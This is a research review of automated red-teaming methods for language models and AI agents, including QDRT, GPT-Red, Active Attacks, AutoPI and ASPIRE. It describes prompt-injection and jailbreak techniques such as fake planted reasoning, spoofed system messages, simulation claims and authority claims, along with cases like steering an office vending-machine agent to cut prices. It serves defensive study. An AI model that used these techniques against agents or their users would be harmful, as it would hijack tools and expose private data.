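The harm scores had no such check. They came from Llama Guard 3, which had also supplied the reward, so the attackers may have learned to exploit its mistakes. Some of the printed examples suggest they did. One reply that scored 0.998 opens as a plan for a workshop to help children express themselves online, and another that scored 0.905 opens with advice on improving a story. Both replies are cut short and might turn harmful later, but the prompts that produced them are barely coherent. The single attackers learned from the same judge, so this problem doesn't necessarily favour QDRT, but it makes the number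 of real failures uncertain for every method.

Wang and colleagues also tested the prompts written for Gemma 2 9B on five other models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. QDRT's prompts again had the highest coverage and QD-Score. QD-Score is the better guide here because a prompt's style stays the same whatever the target, so a set of prompts in many styles keeps much of its coverage when used on another model.

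### Which part of QDRT helped?

QDRT differs from a single GFlowNet attacker in several ways. Wang and colleagues tested some of these differences separately in a smaller experiment against GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The first five rows of the table below describe the versions they tested, from worst to best, and the last two describe versions they did not report.

| Version | Attackers | Prompt names the cell | Buffer for each cell | Division of styles |
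|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNets | One | No | No | None |
| Several GFlowNet attackers | Several | No | No | None |
| The same with cell buffers | Several | No | Yes | None |
| QDRT with random division | Several | Yes | Yes | Random, fixed |
| Full QDRT | Several | Yes | Yes | Reassigned during training |
| Missing | One | Yes | Yes | None |
| Missing | Several | Yes | Yes | None |

Several unspecialised attackers already beat one, so part of QDRT's lead has nothing to do with specialisation. Separate buffers for each cell added more.

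Results improved again when Wang and colleagues made two changes together. They named the target cell in the prompt and rewarded attacks that fell in it, and they divided the styles among the attackers. The first change could work without the second, because an attacker that must target each cell in turn can't get much reward by repeating the same attack, even if it covers the whole grid.

In the main experiment, before any reinforcement learning, naming the cell in the instruction raised a single model's coverage from 60% to 75% on Llama, from 69% to 83% on Gemma and from 73% to 82% on Qwen. With that instruction, the model covered slightly more of the grid than the fully trained GFlowNet attacker on Llama and Qwen, and clearly more on Gemma. Much of the gap between QDRT and GFlowNets may therefore be because the GFlowNet attacker never learned which cells it was supposed to fill.

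QDRT still added 15 to 21 points of coverage to what the instructed single model achieved. Those points could come from the reward for hitting the right cell, the buffers, the extra attackers or the division of styles. A test of what separate weights contribute would give one GPT-2 attacker the same instructions, reward and buffers, and as many attempts as the four specialists have in total. If that attacker also reached about 96%, separate weights would add nothing to coverage, but if it stopped near 80%, the case for them would be strong. A further run with four attackers, each responsible for the whole grid, would separate the effect of specialising from the effect of using several attackers.

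Wang and colleagues tested only teams of two, four and eight attackers on Gemma 2 9B. Coverage was 96%, 98% and 98%, which is too close to the maximum to show much, but two attackers with five or six styles each did nearly as well as eight with one or two. QD-Score rose more clearly, from 91.3 to 93.9 and then 99.6. However, changing only how often four attackers exchanged styles moved the score between 87.3 and 93.9, a larger difference than that between two attackers and four. In the published algorithm, every attacker also trains at every step, so a larger team makes more attempts unless the number of steps is reduced.

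Using GPT-2 also limits how far the result generalises. The model dates from 2019 and is far smaller than the models developers now use as attackers. A small model may struggle to learn eleven styles at once and so benefit from splitting them among specialists, but a larger one might learn them all without difficulty.

### Other trained specialists

In Red-Bandit, Ziakas and colleagues divide the work more finely, training one specialist for each of Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles. Each specialist is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the same 7-billion-parameter model. Training rewards a specialist when Llama Guard classifies its prompt as unsafe, and doesn't use a target model. During an attack, a selection rule called a bandit tries the specialists and gradually uses the more successful ones more often.

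Ziakas and colleagues tested training and selection separately against Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. An untrained model told to use a randomly chosen style succeeded on 38.5% of first attempts. Letting the bandit choose the style raised this to 50.9%, training the specialists raised it to 55.8%, and doing both raised it to 58.7%. Training helped, but a single attacker trained on all ten styles might have improved just as much. Ziakas and colleagues did not train one, so their claim that separate specialists are better than a "monolithic" attacker is untested.

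Collapse can also return when the system chooses among its specialists. One version of the bandit usually picks the specialist with the best record. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it gave 75.7% of attempts to the specialist in hypothetical scenarios. Another version favours specialists it has tried less often, and gave no specialist more than 17.2%. The two versions often differ in which style they choose most. On GPT-4o, the first chose slang most often and the second chose historical scenarios. This casts doubt on Ziakas and colleagues' suggestion that the bandit's choices show which styles a target is weakest against.

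*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing equal teams. Its adversary sends the same harmful request to four models and succeeds if any of them complies. Each model has its own attacker. In the baseline, every attacker trains on all the harmful requests. In the specialised version, further training gradually concentrates each attacker on the requests it handles best. The share of requests that succeeded against at least one model rose from 92.3% to 100%. It rose from 61.5% to 76.7% with one added defence, and from 56.1% to 72.8% with another.

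Both teams have four members, so team size can't explain the gain. But the specialists had 3,000 more training steps. Two cruder ways of specialising used the same number of extra steps but gained only about three to four points over the baseline. The successful version begins by training all four attackers almost equally on every request, so some of its advantage could come from extra general training. A baseline with 3,000 more unspecialised steps would show how much. The experiment also gives each attacker a different target, whereas a developer testing one model needs specialists that find different weaknesses in it.

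### Variety without separate specialists

Active Attacks uses several attackers in turn to find failures. In each round, Yun and colleagues train the target to refuse the attacks found so far and replace the attacker with a fresh copy. Attacks that used to work no longer earn much reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. The attackers therefore specialise without anyone listing styles in advance. Yun and colleagues then train a single attacker on the successful prompts from every round.

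Active Attacks compared its final attacker with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker that had the same number of reward queries. After the target had learned to refuse the GFlowNet attacker's prompts, 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks still worked. When the target had instead learned to refuse the Active Attacks prompts, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts worked. The additional training of the target increased total training time by about 6%. The final attacker is a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, so one model can evidently retain much of what several attackers discovered. Separate attackers may therefore be more useful for finding attacks than for storing them. However, the experiment changed the target as well as restarting the attacker, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

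A single attacker can also receive a direct reward for variety. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) have a language model generate many attack goals, each with its own test of success. They train one attacker to pursue these goals, with an extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. They report considerably more varied attacks than earlier general methods produced. Their setup is close to the one-attacker condition missing from QDRT. Wang and colleagues cite the work but did not include it among their baselines.

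*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards one attacker for using strategies that are rare among its current attempts, and discourages it from reusing personas, framings and output formats. After training against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies on frontier models as the strongest baseline did. Unlike QDRT's coverage, this count includes only strategies that worked.

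## The case for one strong general attacker

Varied training might be enough to keep a single attacker's attacks varied, without a list of styles or a bonus for novelty. OpenAI tried this with GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues trained with about as much compute as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. That makes it the largest published safety training run.

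They want an attacker that works immediately on any target, tool or scenario, including ones that weren't in its training. They also want it to produce different kinds of attack for the same goal. A developer could then keep training a model against this one attacker "without requiring many different specialized attacker models".

A strong general attacker is appealing largely because it can adapt when targets change. It can test how a new target behaves and choose an approach that nobody listed. A list of specialisms reflects the weaknesses people knew about when they wrote it, and a target trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn to resist those while remaining open to others. A general attacker may also reuse skills across settings. Practice at hiding instructions in emails, for example, may help it hide them in web pages, whereas separate specialists would each have to learn the skill.

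### How GPT-Red works

In a typical training scenario, the target is doing an ordinary job, such as searching the web, handling email or repairing code. The system pauses the target and lets GPT-Red change one thing it is about to read, such as a search result. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest request and the original text. Its goal might be to make the target send private data to an outside address.

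Each time GPT-Red tries a draft attack, it gets a record of what the target did, feedback from judge models, and often the probabilities that the target gave to each word. It can also write a program that tests many versions of an attack at once. In one published example, it ran five versions five times each. Four worked every time, and the other worked once. Only the attack that GPT-Red submits counts towards its reward.

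Wallace and colleagues tested whether this access helps, using an attacker with no special training. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attacks than when it made separate attempts. The difference was clearest when it had many queries.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker and its targets train at the same time. GPT-Red gets a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the target gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the targets improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In smaller self-play experiments, simple attempts to override the target's instructions appeared first, and attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning appeared later.

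Later versions of the attacker in these experiments were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target, so they apparently had not forgotten their old techniques. Attackers trained against a fixed target did worse against unfamiliar models and were more likely to collapse.

The scenarios are varied because OpenAI converted them from tasks it already used to train its models. They cover web search, email and calendars, programming, and tools that outside developers might define. In some, GPT-Red must put its instructions in an image, such as a scanned document or an advertisement. Others are jailbreaks, in which it steers a conversation towards a harmful request. GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so it is mainly a generalist within prompt injection.

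An attacker rewarded for success will learn to cheat if it can. Programs and judge models therefore reject attacks that break the scenario's rules, for example by being too long or by changing something no outsider could control, and rejected attacks get no reward. A doctored image must keep the facts that the target needs for its original task. In jailbreak scenarios, the checks reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask the target to translate it.

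### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people with varying experience attacked 13 models. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1, one of the 13 models. In the company's announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The announcement gives no query budget for GPT-Red or the people.

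The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which anyone in the original competition broke GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues later collected successful attacks for a benchmark, taking at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. The 109 they collected against GPT-5.1 must have come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. GPT-5.1 was also added to the competition late and received fewer attempts than the other models.

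The most likely explanation is that the 13% is an average over individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe removing the human-written attack from each test case and having GPT-Red write a new one. If the 13% is such an average, they compared a typical human attack with the one GPT-Red chose after testing many drafts. OpenAI's copy may also have been harder to beat, since the competition's organisers had switched off GPT-5.1's reasoning. The result is good evidence that GPT-Red's final attacks are much more reliable than most human ones, but weaker evidence that GPT-Red can break more scenarios than a crowd can.

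Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

Wallace and colleagues show the results for GPT-5.5 only in charts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries, so its training helped as well as its access to the target.

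A second comparison gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a programming agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers could move between tasks and use what they had learned. In three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Wallace and colleagues plotted progress against the amount of text each attacker generated. This is a fairer basis for comparison than the number of attempts, but it does not account for GPT-Red's training.

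GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used its attack on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. In another transfer test, Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against earlier GPT-5 models, where the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often.

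All of these tests measure attack success, not how many kinds of attack GPT-Red used. They show that one attacker can handle unfamiliar scenarios, tools and targets, which is half of OpenAI's case, though the named target models all came from OpenAI.

Wallace and colleagues judge the variety of the attacks mainly by reading them. They report strong diversity between attempts, even in the same scenario, but give no score. At least three of the eight randomly chosen attacks they print plant fake reasoning for the target to mistake for its own. OpenAI presented this as a new class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. Competitors also used fake reasoning, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it had the highest success rate of any strategy in the competition. GPT-Red may well have discovered the technique independently, but people had found the weakness too.

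### Why attackers collapse

Developers have known about this problem since they began training attackers by reinforcement learning. In 2022, most of the questions from Perez and colleagues' attacker came to share a single word. Two years later, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described attackers that either repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Beutel and colleagues introduced their varied goals and novelty bonus to address this problem. GPT-Red keeps the varied goals, but the reward Wallace and colleagues describe has no novelty bonus.

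A little arithmetic shows why success alone is a poor incentive for variety. Suppose an attacker uses technique k on a share π_k of its attempts, and the technique works on a share s_k of them. Its overall success rate is

s̄ = Σ_k π_k s_k

An attacker's overall success rate is a weighted average of the success rates of its techniques, so it can't exceed that of the best one. If fictional framing works 50% of the time and false authority works 45% of the time, an attacker that splits its attempts equally between them succeeds 47.5% of the time, while one that always uses fictional framing succeeds 50% of the time. Rewarding the attacker for its overall success rate therefore encourages it to drop false authority, even though the target is almost as weak against it.

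The attacker may not even settle on the best technique. In the simplest kind of training, the push towards technique k is proportional to π_k(s_k − s̄), where π_k is the share of attempts that use k, s_k is the success rate of those attempts, and s̄ is the average success rate across all attempts. Suppose the attacker uses technique A on 80% of attempts and succeeds on 30% of them, uses B on 10% and succeeds on 40% of them, and uses C on the remaining 10% and never succeeds. The average success rate is 28%, so the push is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 towards A and 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012 towards B. Although B works better, A gets the bigger push because the attacker tries it eight times as often. The attacker can therefore come to favour a technique it found early before it has properly explored better ones.

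In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft team reported this kind of collapse in a 14-billion-parameter attacker. After 200 training steps against GPT-4.1, it almost always presented harmful requests as research for a thriller or crime novel. The team tried two ways of keeping the attacker's word choice more random. The first raised a measure of variety in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34, but the attack success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The second changed neither figure noticeably.

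With the first method, the attacker also invented documentaries, training courses and consultancy projects, but it still put the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. The team concluded that a reward for variety has to apply to strategies, because random wording doesn't produce new ones. The remedies they suggested but did not test included giving the attacker different instructions during training and using a varied pool of targets.

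In Wallace and colleagues' early self-play runs, each attacker faced only one defender and often ended up using a narrow class of attacks. They then trained against a varied pool of many defenders at once, especially models that were highly resistant to different types of attack. No single technique would work well on all of them, so the attacker could do better by probing each defender for its particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues say this made the attacks more diverse, but they don't report a measure of diversity for either setup.

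### How variety fell in three training runs

Tava measured, step by step, how an attacker lost variety as it trained. The attacker was Qwen2.5 14B, which could choose its own techniques, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

In each round, the attacker trained twice and the target once. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 attacks in all. A judge model gave each attack a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. The target then learned to refuse the attacks that had succeeded, and also trained on harmless requests so that it wouldn't start refusing everything. Tava limited the size of each update and removed a known bias towards long outputs, so that faulty training was less likely to cause the narrowing. Each of the three runs lasted twelve rounds.

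After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between the attacks on request b after u updates. Attack diversity retention, or ADR, compares this with the untrained attacker:

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Tava decided in advance to count variety as reduced only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker had also become more successful. The table gives ADR and the share of the 26 requests on which the first attack worked against the original target.

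| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR, round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR, round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR, round 12, attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attack success, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attack success, round 4 | 42% | 4% | 35% |
| First-attack success, round 8 | 92% | 38% | 58% |
| First-attack success, round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

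Only the round 12 results met Tava's criterion, although Run 1 missed it by 0.004 at round 8. Early in training, ADR rose as high as 1.41 in Run 1 and 1.66 in Run 2. First-attack success rose sharply over the twelve rounds. With eight attempts per request, all three trained attackers succeeded on every request, so an evaluation that reported only success would have rated all three as excellent.

The mix of techniques changed too. Tava automatically labelled each successful attack with the closest of seven descriptions. Requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests for the material in another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%.

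The runs did not all narrow in the same way, however. By the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of Run 1's successes and 32% of Run 3's, where three other techniques each accounted for between 17% and 30%. Yet both runs had an ADR of 0.63. ADR measures how similar the attacks on one request are, and those attacks can become much less varied while the attacker still uses several techniques overall.

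Part of the fall in spread arose because the attacks grew longer during training, and long attacks tend to have more similar embeddings even when the attacker is untrained. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss of spread was 28–32% instead of 37–39%. The confidence intervals for the length-matched ADR all extended above 0.75, reaching 0.84 in Run 1, but stayed below 1. Tava decided to stop the runs after seeing the intervals fall below the threshold, which makes the final results look somewhat more certain than they are.

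Tava trained every attacker in the same way, so the experiment can't show which part of the training narrowed the range of attacks. It does show that an attacker's range can narrow even while its target keeps learning, as happened with the attackers at OpenAI when they faced a single defender.

### Whether varied targets and goals can replace specialisms

Varied defenders change the attacker's incentive because each technique's success rate depends on the target. An attacker that can tell its targets apart does best by using the most effective technique against each one. Varied goals and scenarios have the same effect, since a technique that works in an email may fail in code. A general attacker can learn a wide range of techniques this way without anyone writing a list of specialisms.

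But for any one target in any one scenario, the reward still favours a single technique. This is a problem for a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible in one new model. Self-play helps somewhat, because when the target learns to resist the best technique, another becomes the best. The attacks therefore vary during training, but the finished attacker may not keep using the techniques it learned earlier. Yun and colleagues dealt with this in Active Attacks by training their final attacker on successful prompts from every round.

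A varied set of targets also won't produce varied attacks if one technique works on most of them. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all based on the claim that the target was inside a simulation, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker that discovered this template early could have earned rewards across much of the competition without learning anything else. The remedy therefore depends on choosing targets that already resist such general attacks, as Wallace and colleagues tried to do.

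Wallace and colleagues' main evidence that it worked is a test with nine defender models that did not learn during the experiment. They trained an early version of GPT-Red against all nine, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the researchers conclude that GPT-Red had found different strategies for different models, not just techniques that work on all of them.

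That is a reasonable reading, but attacks can fail to transfer for other reasons. Some defenders may be stronger than others. In the human competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Chance also affects the results, since a successful attack often failed when Dziemian and colleagues ran it again on the same model. Even if GPT-Red did tailor its attacks to each defender, that would only show that its attacks vary between targets. The test did not measure how many weaknesses it finds in a single target.

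The training of GPT-5.6 offers some indirect evidence. After OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's success rate in the rebuilt competition fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 might have become robust in general, or it might only have learned to recognise the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the competition, none worked on GPT-5.6, which suggests that its defences extend beyond GPT-Red's style. But nobody had adapted those attacks to the new model. On other attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

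Wallace and colleagues never compared GPT-Red with a team of specialists, so their results don't show that one general attacker makes such a team unnecessary. They did test GPT-5.6 with attacks from separate training runs that had specialised in fake reasoning, false system instructions, and short prompts that exploit ambiguous rules. They don't say whether those runs specialised by design or because the attackers collapsed onto one strategy, or whether GPT-Red could find the same weaknesses by itself. But they do say that GPT-Red readily follows guidance about which strategy to use, so it could also have acted as each specialist.

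## The case for one model given many narrow assignments

GPT-Red follows guidance readily, which suggests a compromise. A developer could keep one capable attacker and tell it which technique to use on each attempt, so that it specialises only for that attempt.

Supporters of this approach agree that attackers tend to fall back on a few techniques when they choose their own, but think this can be prevented without several models or a long training run. An attacker working through a list has to try the fortieth technique even if the third worked well in the last scenario. The list may also draw out techniques that the model knows but wouldn't use unprompted, much as naming the wanted harm and style raised a single model's coverage in QDRT. Because the specialists all use the same model, upgrading it improves all of them.

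Damianakis and Psounis want a wide range of attacks because developers train models on the successful ones, and training on too narrow a set can make a model worse at resisting other attacks. They cite two examples. L. He and colleagues trained a model on additional attacks that clustered around two templates, and the success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic found that early versions of a Claude model, after training to recognise injections in tool outputs, became more likely to follow instructions planted in text pasted by a user.

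### The list of techniques

The approach needs a good list of assignments. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present one, called PIAtlas, in *SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection attacks. They point out that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10^250 possible texts of fifty tokens. No attacker can search them all, and one that makes small changes to known attacks will stay close to those attacks.

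PIAtlas sorts attacks by how the text gets a model to obey, regardless of the requested action or how the text reaches the model. It treats a model's response to a text as a series of six decisions, such as judging where the text came from and whether there is a good reason to comply. Each of the six classes of attack interferes with one decision. The classes divide into 34 techniques, and those into 132 sub-techniques.

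| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding instructions | The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to read and inspect | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 | 18 |

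Damianakis and Psounis compared the list with real attacks by merging twenty public datasets into 444,498 attack instructions and labelling thousands of them. Most of the labelled instructions combined several techniques. They also clustered attack templates without using the labels, after instructing the embedding model to represent how each text was built. The clusters' agreement with PIAtlas was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, so the classes reflect real differences between attacks but don't have sharp boundaries.

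The comparison also showed that the usual benchmarks for AI agent defences contained attacks from only two to four of the six classes. Structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering were much more common in attacks by humans facing a live defence than in the curated datasets.

### How AutoPI assigns techniques

AutoPI turns the list into assignments. Its main test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 scenarios in which an AI agent handles simulated banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The attacker controls some of the text on the article's web page and tries to make the agent send the colleague a phishing link.

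The first attempt uses a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo. If it fails, AutoPI begins trying the 132 sub-techniques, once each. It starts with those that Damianakis and Psounis thought most likely to work, mainly in structural spoofing, and leaves most of the obfuscation ones until near the end. In the phishing scenario, the seventh attempt succeeded with text that looked like a status or error message.

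If the whole sweep fails, AutoPI tries three new versions of each failed attack. A judge model reads the record of what the agent did, classifies the failure and adds one sentence about the cause, for example that the agent treated the planted text as ordinary data or noticed that it was out of place. The judge doesn't suggest a correction, so the attacker has to find one within the same sub-technique. The attacker also sees the document around the planted text, so that it can match the style.

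The maximum is therefore 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts per scenario. AutoPI normally stops at the first success, so it tries a technique near the end of the list only in scenarios where every earlier attempt failed.

A single open model, Qwen3.6-35B, wrote the attacks and judged the failures, without any special training. The assignments strongly influenced its attacks, but it didn't always follow them. Damianakis and Psounis later had Claude Opus 5.5 label the successful attacks from their text alone. Among those from the first pass through the list, 73% showed the assigned sub-technique, 78% the assigned technique and 85% the assigned class.

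### AutoPI and its rivals

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other attackers, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target too. *Climbing the Hill* (CtH) is a small, four-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning against three increasingly resistant targets. PIMiner builds a library of strategies by practising, here on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, and then uses the library unchanged. AutoDojo has a language model repeatedly rewrite its attacks for the target, without any prior training.

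The table also includes two simpler versions of AutoPI, one that makes a single pass through the list and one that keeps rewriting AgentDojo's fixed attack without using the list. The success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked.

| Attacker | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) | Scenarios broken | Attempts allowed per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
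| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 78 | 42.9% | 529 |
| AutoPI, one pass only | 26 | 54 | 24.4% | 133 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed attack | 20 | 35 | 68.2% | 601 |
| CtH | 21 | 38 | 84.1% | 41 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% | 32 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | 62.2%, without office work | 99 for each place to plant text, plus 5 replays |

The success rates for CtH, PIMiner and the full sweep were measured with equal amounts of compute, including training. AutoPI's simpler versions used less than that amount, and AutoDojo used about three times that amount. The technique counts come from longer runs, in which CtH and PIMiner had up to 100 attempts per scenario. The larger budget gave those two methods more chances to find techniques, so it can't explain AutoPI's lead.

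AutoPI's full sweep succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, while its three rivals together succeeded with 28. Six techniques, including encoding, switching languages and fiction, worked only for AutoPI, and three worked only for its rivals. The target was therefore vulnerable to all 34 techniques, but each rival missed at least twelve.

The rivals' successes were also concentrated. Over 99% of CtH's successes contained an authority claim, and 95% contained an argument that the agent was obliged to act. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes, and five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of AutoDojo's. With the full sweep, no technique appeared in more than 72% of successes. That share is still high because some techniques also appear in attacks built around a different one, but the remaining successes were spread much more widely. On this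 benchmark, AutoPI's lead also holds when every attacker has the same number of successes.

The full sweep was, however, a poor way to break scenarios. CtH broke 42.6% of them on its first attempt, almost exactly the share that the full sweep broke with up to 529 attempts. The gap was widest on office work, the hardest of the four groups. CtH broke 75.2% of those scenarios in its run at equal cost, while the full sweep broke only about 21%, judging by the overall figures. Training had given CtH a small set of very effective attacks, and a list of techniques did not make up for the lack of that training.

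AutoDojo offers a closer comparison because it and AutoPI both used the same Qwen model to write attacks, without training it. Without the office scenarios, the full sweep broke 73.6%, compared with AutoDojo's 62.2%, using about a third as much computing. The sweep also covered ten more techniques, although the office scenarios gave it more opportunities. This is good evidence that working through a list can improve an untrained attacker, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because AutoDojo has its own menu of strategies and uses feedback differently.

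### What the list costs in success rate

The comparison between AutoPI's own strategies is better controlled because both use the same attacker, judge and target. With 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting the fixed attack broke 67.0% of scenarios and succeeded with 20 techniques. The full sweep broke 42.9% and succeeded with 31 techniques.

The full sweep gives each sub-technique at most four attempts in a scenario, while the other strategy uses hundreds on variants of a single attack that was already fairly good. Four attempts are often too few to turn a near miss into a success, but they add up across the benchmark. Suppose a sub-technique works once in a thousand attempts. It has a 0.4% chance of breaking any one scenario in four attempts, but over 500 scenarios it gets 2,000 attempts and has an 86% chance of working at least once. The sweep can therefore find many rare weaknesses across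 a benchmark while failing in most individual scenarios.

Running both strategies broke 70.6% of scenarios and covered 32 techniques. That was only 2.4 percentage points more scenarios than rewriting alone broke with its full budget of 601 attempts, but twelve more techniques. The sweep mostly found new ways to break scenarios that rewriting could already break. A developer who only needs to know which tasks are unsafe would gain little from the sweep, but one collecting attacks to train the next model could gain a lot.

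The result is weaker evidence against a general attacker than it may seem. AutoPI instructs the attacker to keep the same style when rewriting the fixed attack, and 99% of the successes kept at least one of the original techniques. The experiment therefore compares 132 narrow assignments with one narrow assignment. Damianakis and Psounis did not run the same Qwen model for 529 attempts in which it was free to use any technique. Such a run might have collapsed into a few techniques, but it might also have achieved some of the sweep's variety without a list.

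AutoPI could make 529 attempts because each took only about 0.6 seconds of computing on one graphics processor, compared with 1.8 for CtH, excluding training, and 14.4 for PIMiner. Against an expensive commercial model, the target's fees might matter more than the attacker's computing, and every attempt would add to them. After 100 attempts per scenario, the full sweep had covered 24 techniques, only slightly more than PIMiner's 22 and CtH's 21, so most of its lead came from attempts that the other two did not make.

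### Weak starting attacks and resistant targets

AgentDojo's fixed attack gives the rewriting strategy a good start, since it breaks 10.4% of scenarios by itself. Damianakis and Psounis also tried AutoPI on IPI Arena, the 41 scenarios released after the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. The same fixed attack broke none of them. With 529 attempts, the full sweep broke 14 scenarios and rewriting broke 12, and the sweep also covered more classes of attack. This fits the idea that a list is most useful to a developer who doesn't start with a good attack, but a difference of two scenarios is small.

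The full sweep also came close to the trained attackers on IPI Arena, where PIMiner broke 16 scenarios and CtH broke 15. PIMiner had built its library partly from 20 of the IPI Arena scenarios. On the other 21, AutoPI broke ten, PIMiner nine and CtH eight. AutoPI did this even though its attacker model refused some of the goals and so produced no usable text for 24% of the sweep's attempts. Developers who rely on prompts have no direct way to train away these refusals.

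The attacks on Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model that resisted nearly everything, produced too few successes to separate the attackers. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI had a success rate 20–50% higher than its rivals and covered 25–400% more classes, but it broke only six of 97 scenarios. CtH and PIMiner each broke five, and AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it attempted. Six successes in 97 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 13%.

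The coverage figures depend on the same few attacks. AutoPI's successes covered five of the six classes, compared with four for CtH, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo. But AutoPI begins with AgentDojo's fixed attack, which accounts for four of its six successes and three of its five classes. The other two successes added one class each. With one fewer success, AutoPI would have tied with CtH in scenarios and might have tied in classes. AutoPI also had 529 attempts per scenario to CtH's 100, and the comparison was not adjusted for cost.

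### One model in two roles

An assignment can also specify the kind of search. *ASPIRE* uses one model in two roles. In the "explore" role, the model looks for new kinds of failure, and in the "exploit" role, it repairs attacks that nearly worked and checks whether successful ones also work elsewhere. It proposes up to eight tests per role in each of eight rounds.

Both roles work from a map of the target agent. To build it, ASPIRE examines the agent's tools before any attack and records where outside text could enter, which tools would read it and what damage could follow. A path might run from a calendar entry, through the agent's planning, to an email it sends. Each test adds evidence about where a path works and where the agent blocks it, so ASPIRE can direct the explore role towards untested paths and the exploit role towards promising ones. A separate step writes the planted text and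 an innocent user request that will lead the agent to read it.

A comparison of four versions of the system, all with Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target, shows the effect of separating the roles. Here the success rate is the share of all tests that worked, and each vulnerability is a different combination of consequence, method and place where the attacker plants the text.

| Version of ASPIRE | Success rate on AgentDojo | Distinct vulnerabilities |
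|---|---|---|
| Explore role only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit role only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both roles | 52.4% | 96 |
| One general role using the same map | 34.7% | Not given |

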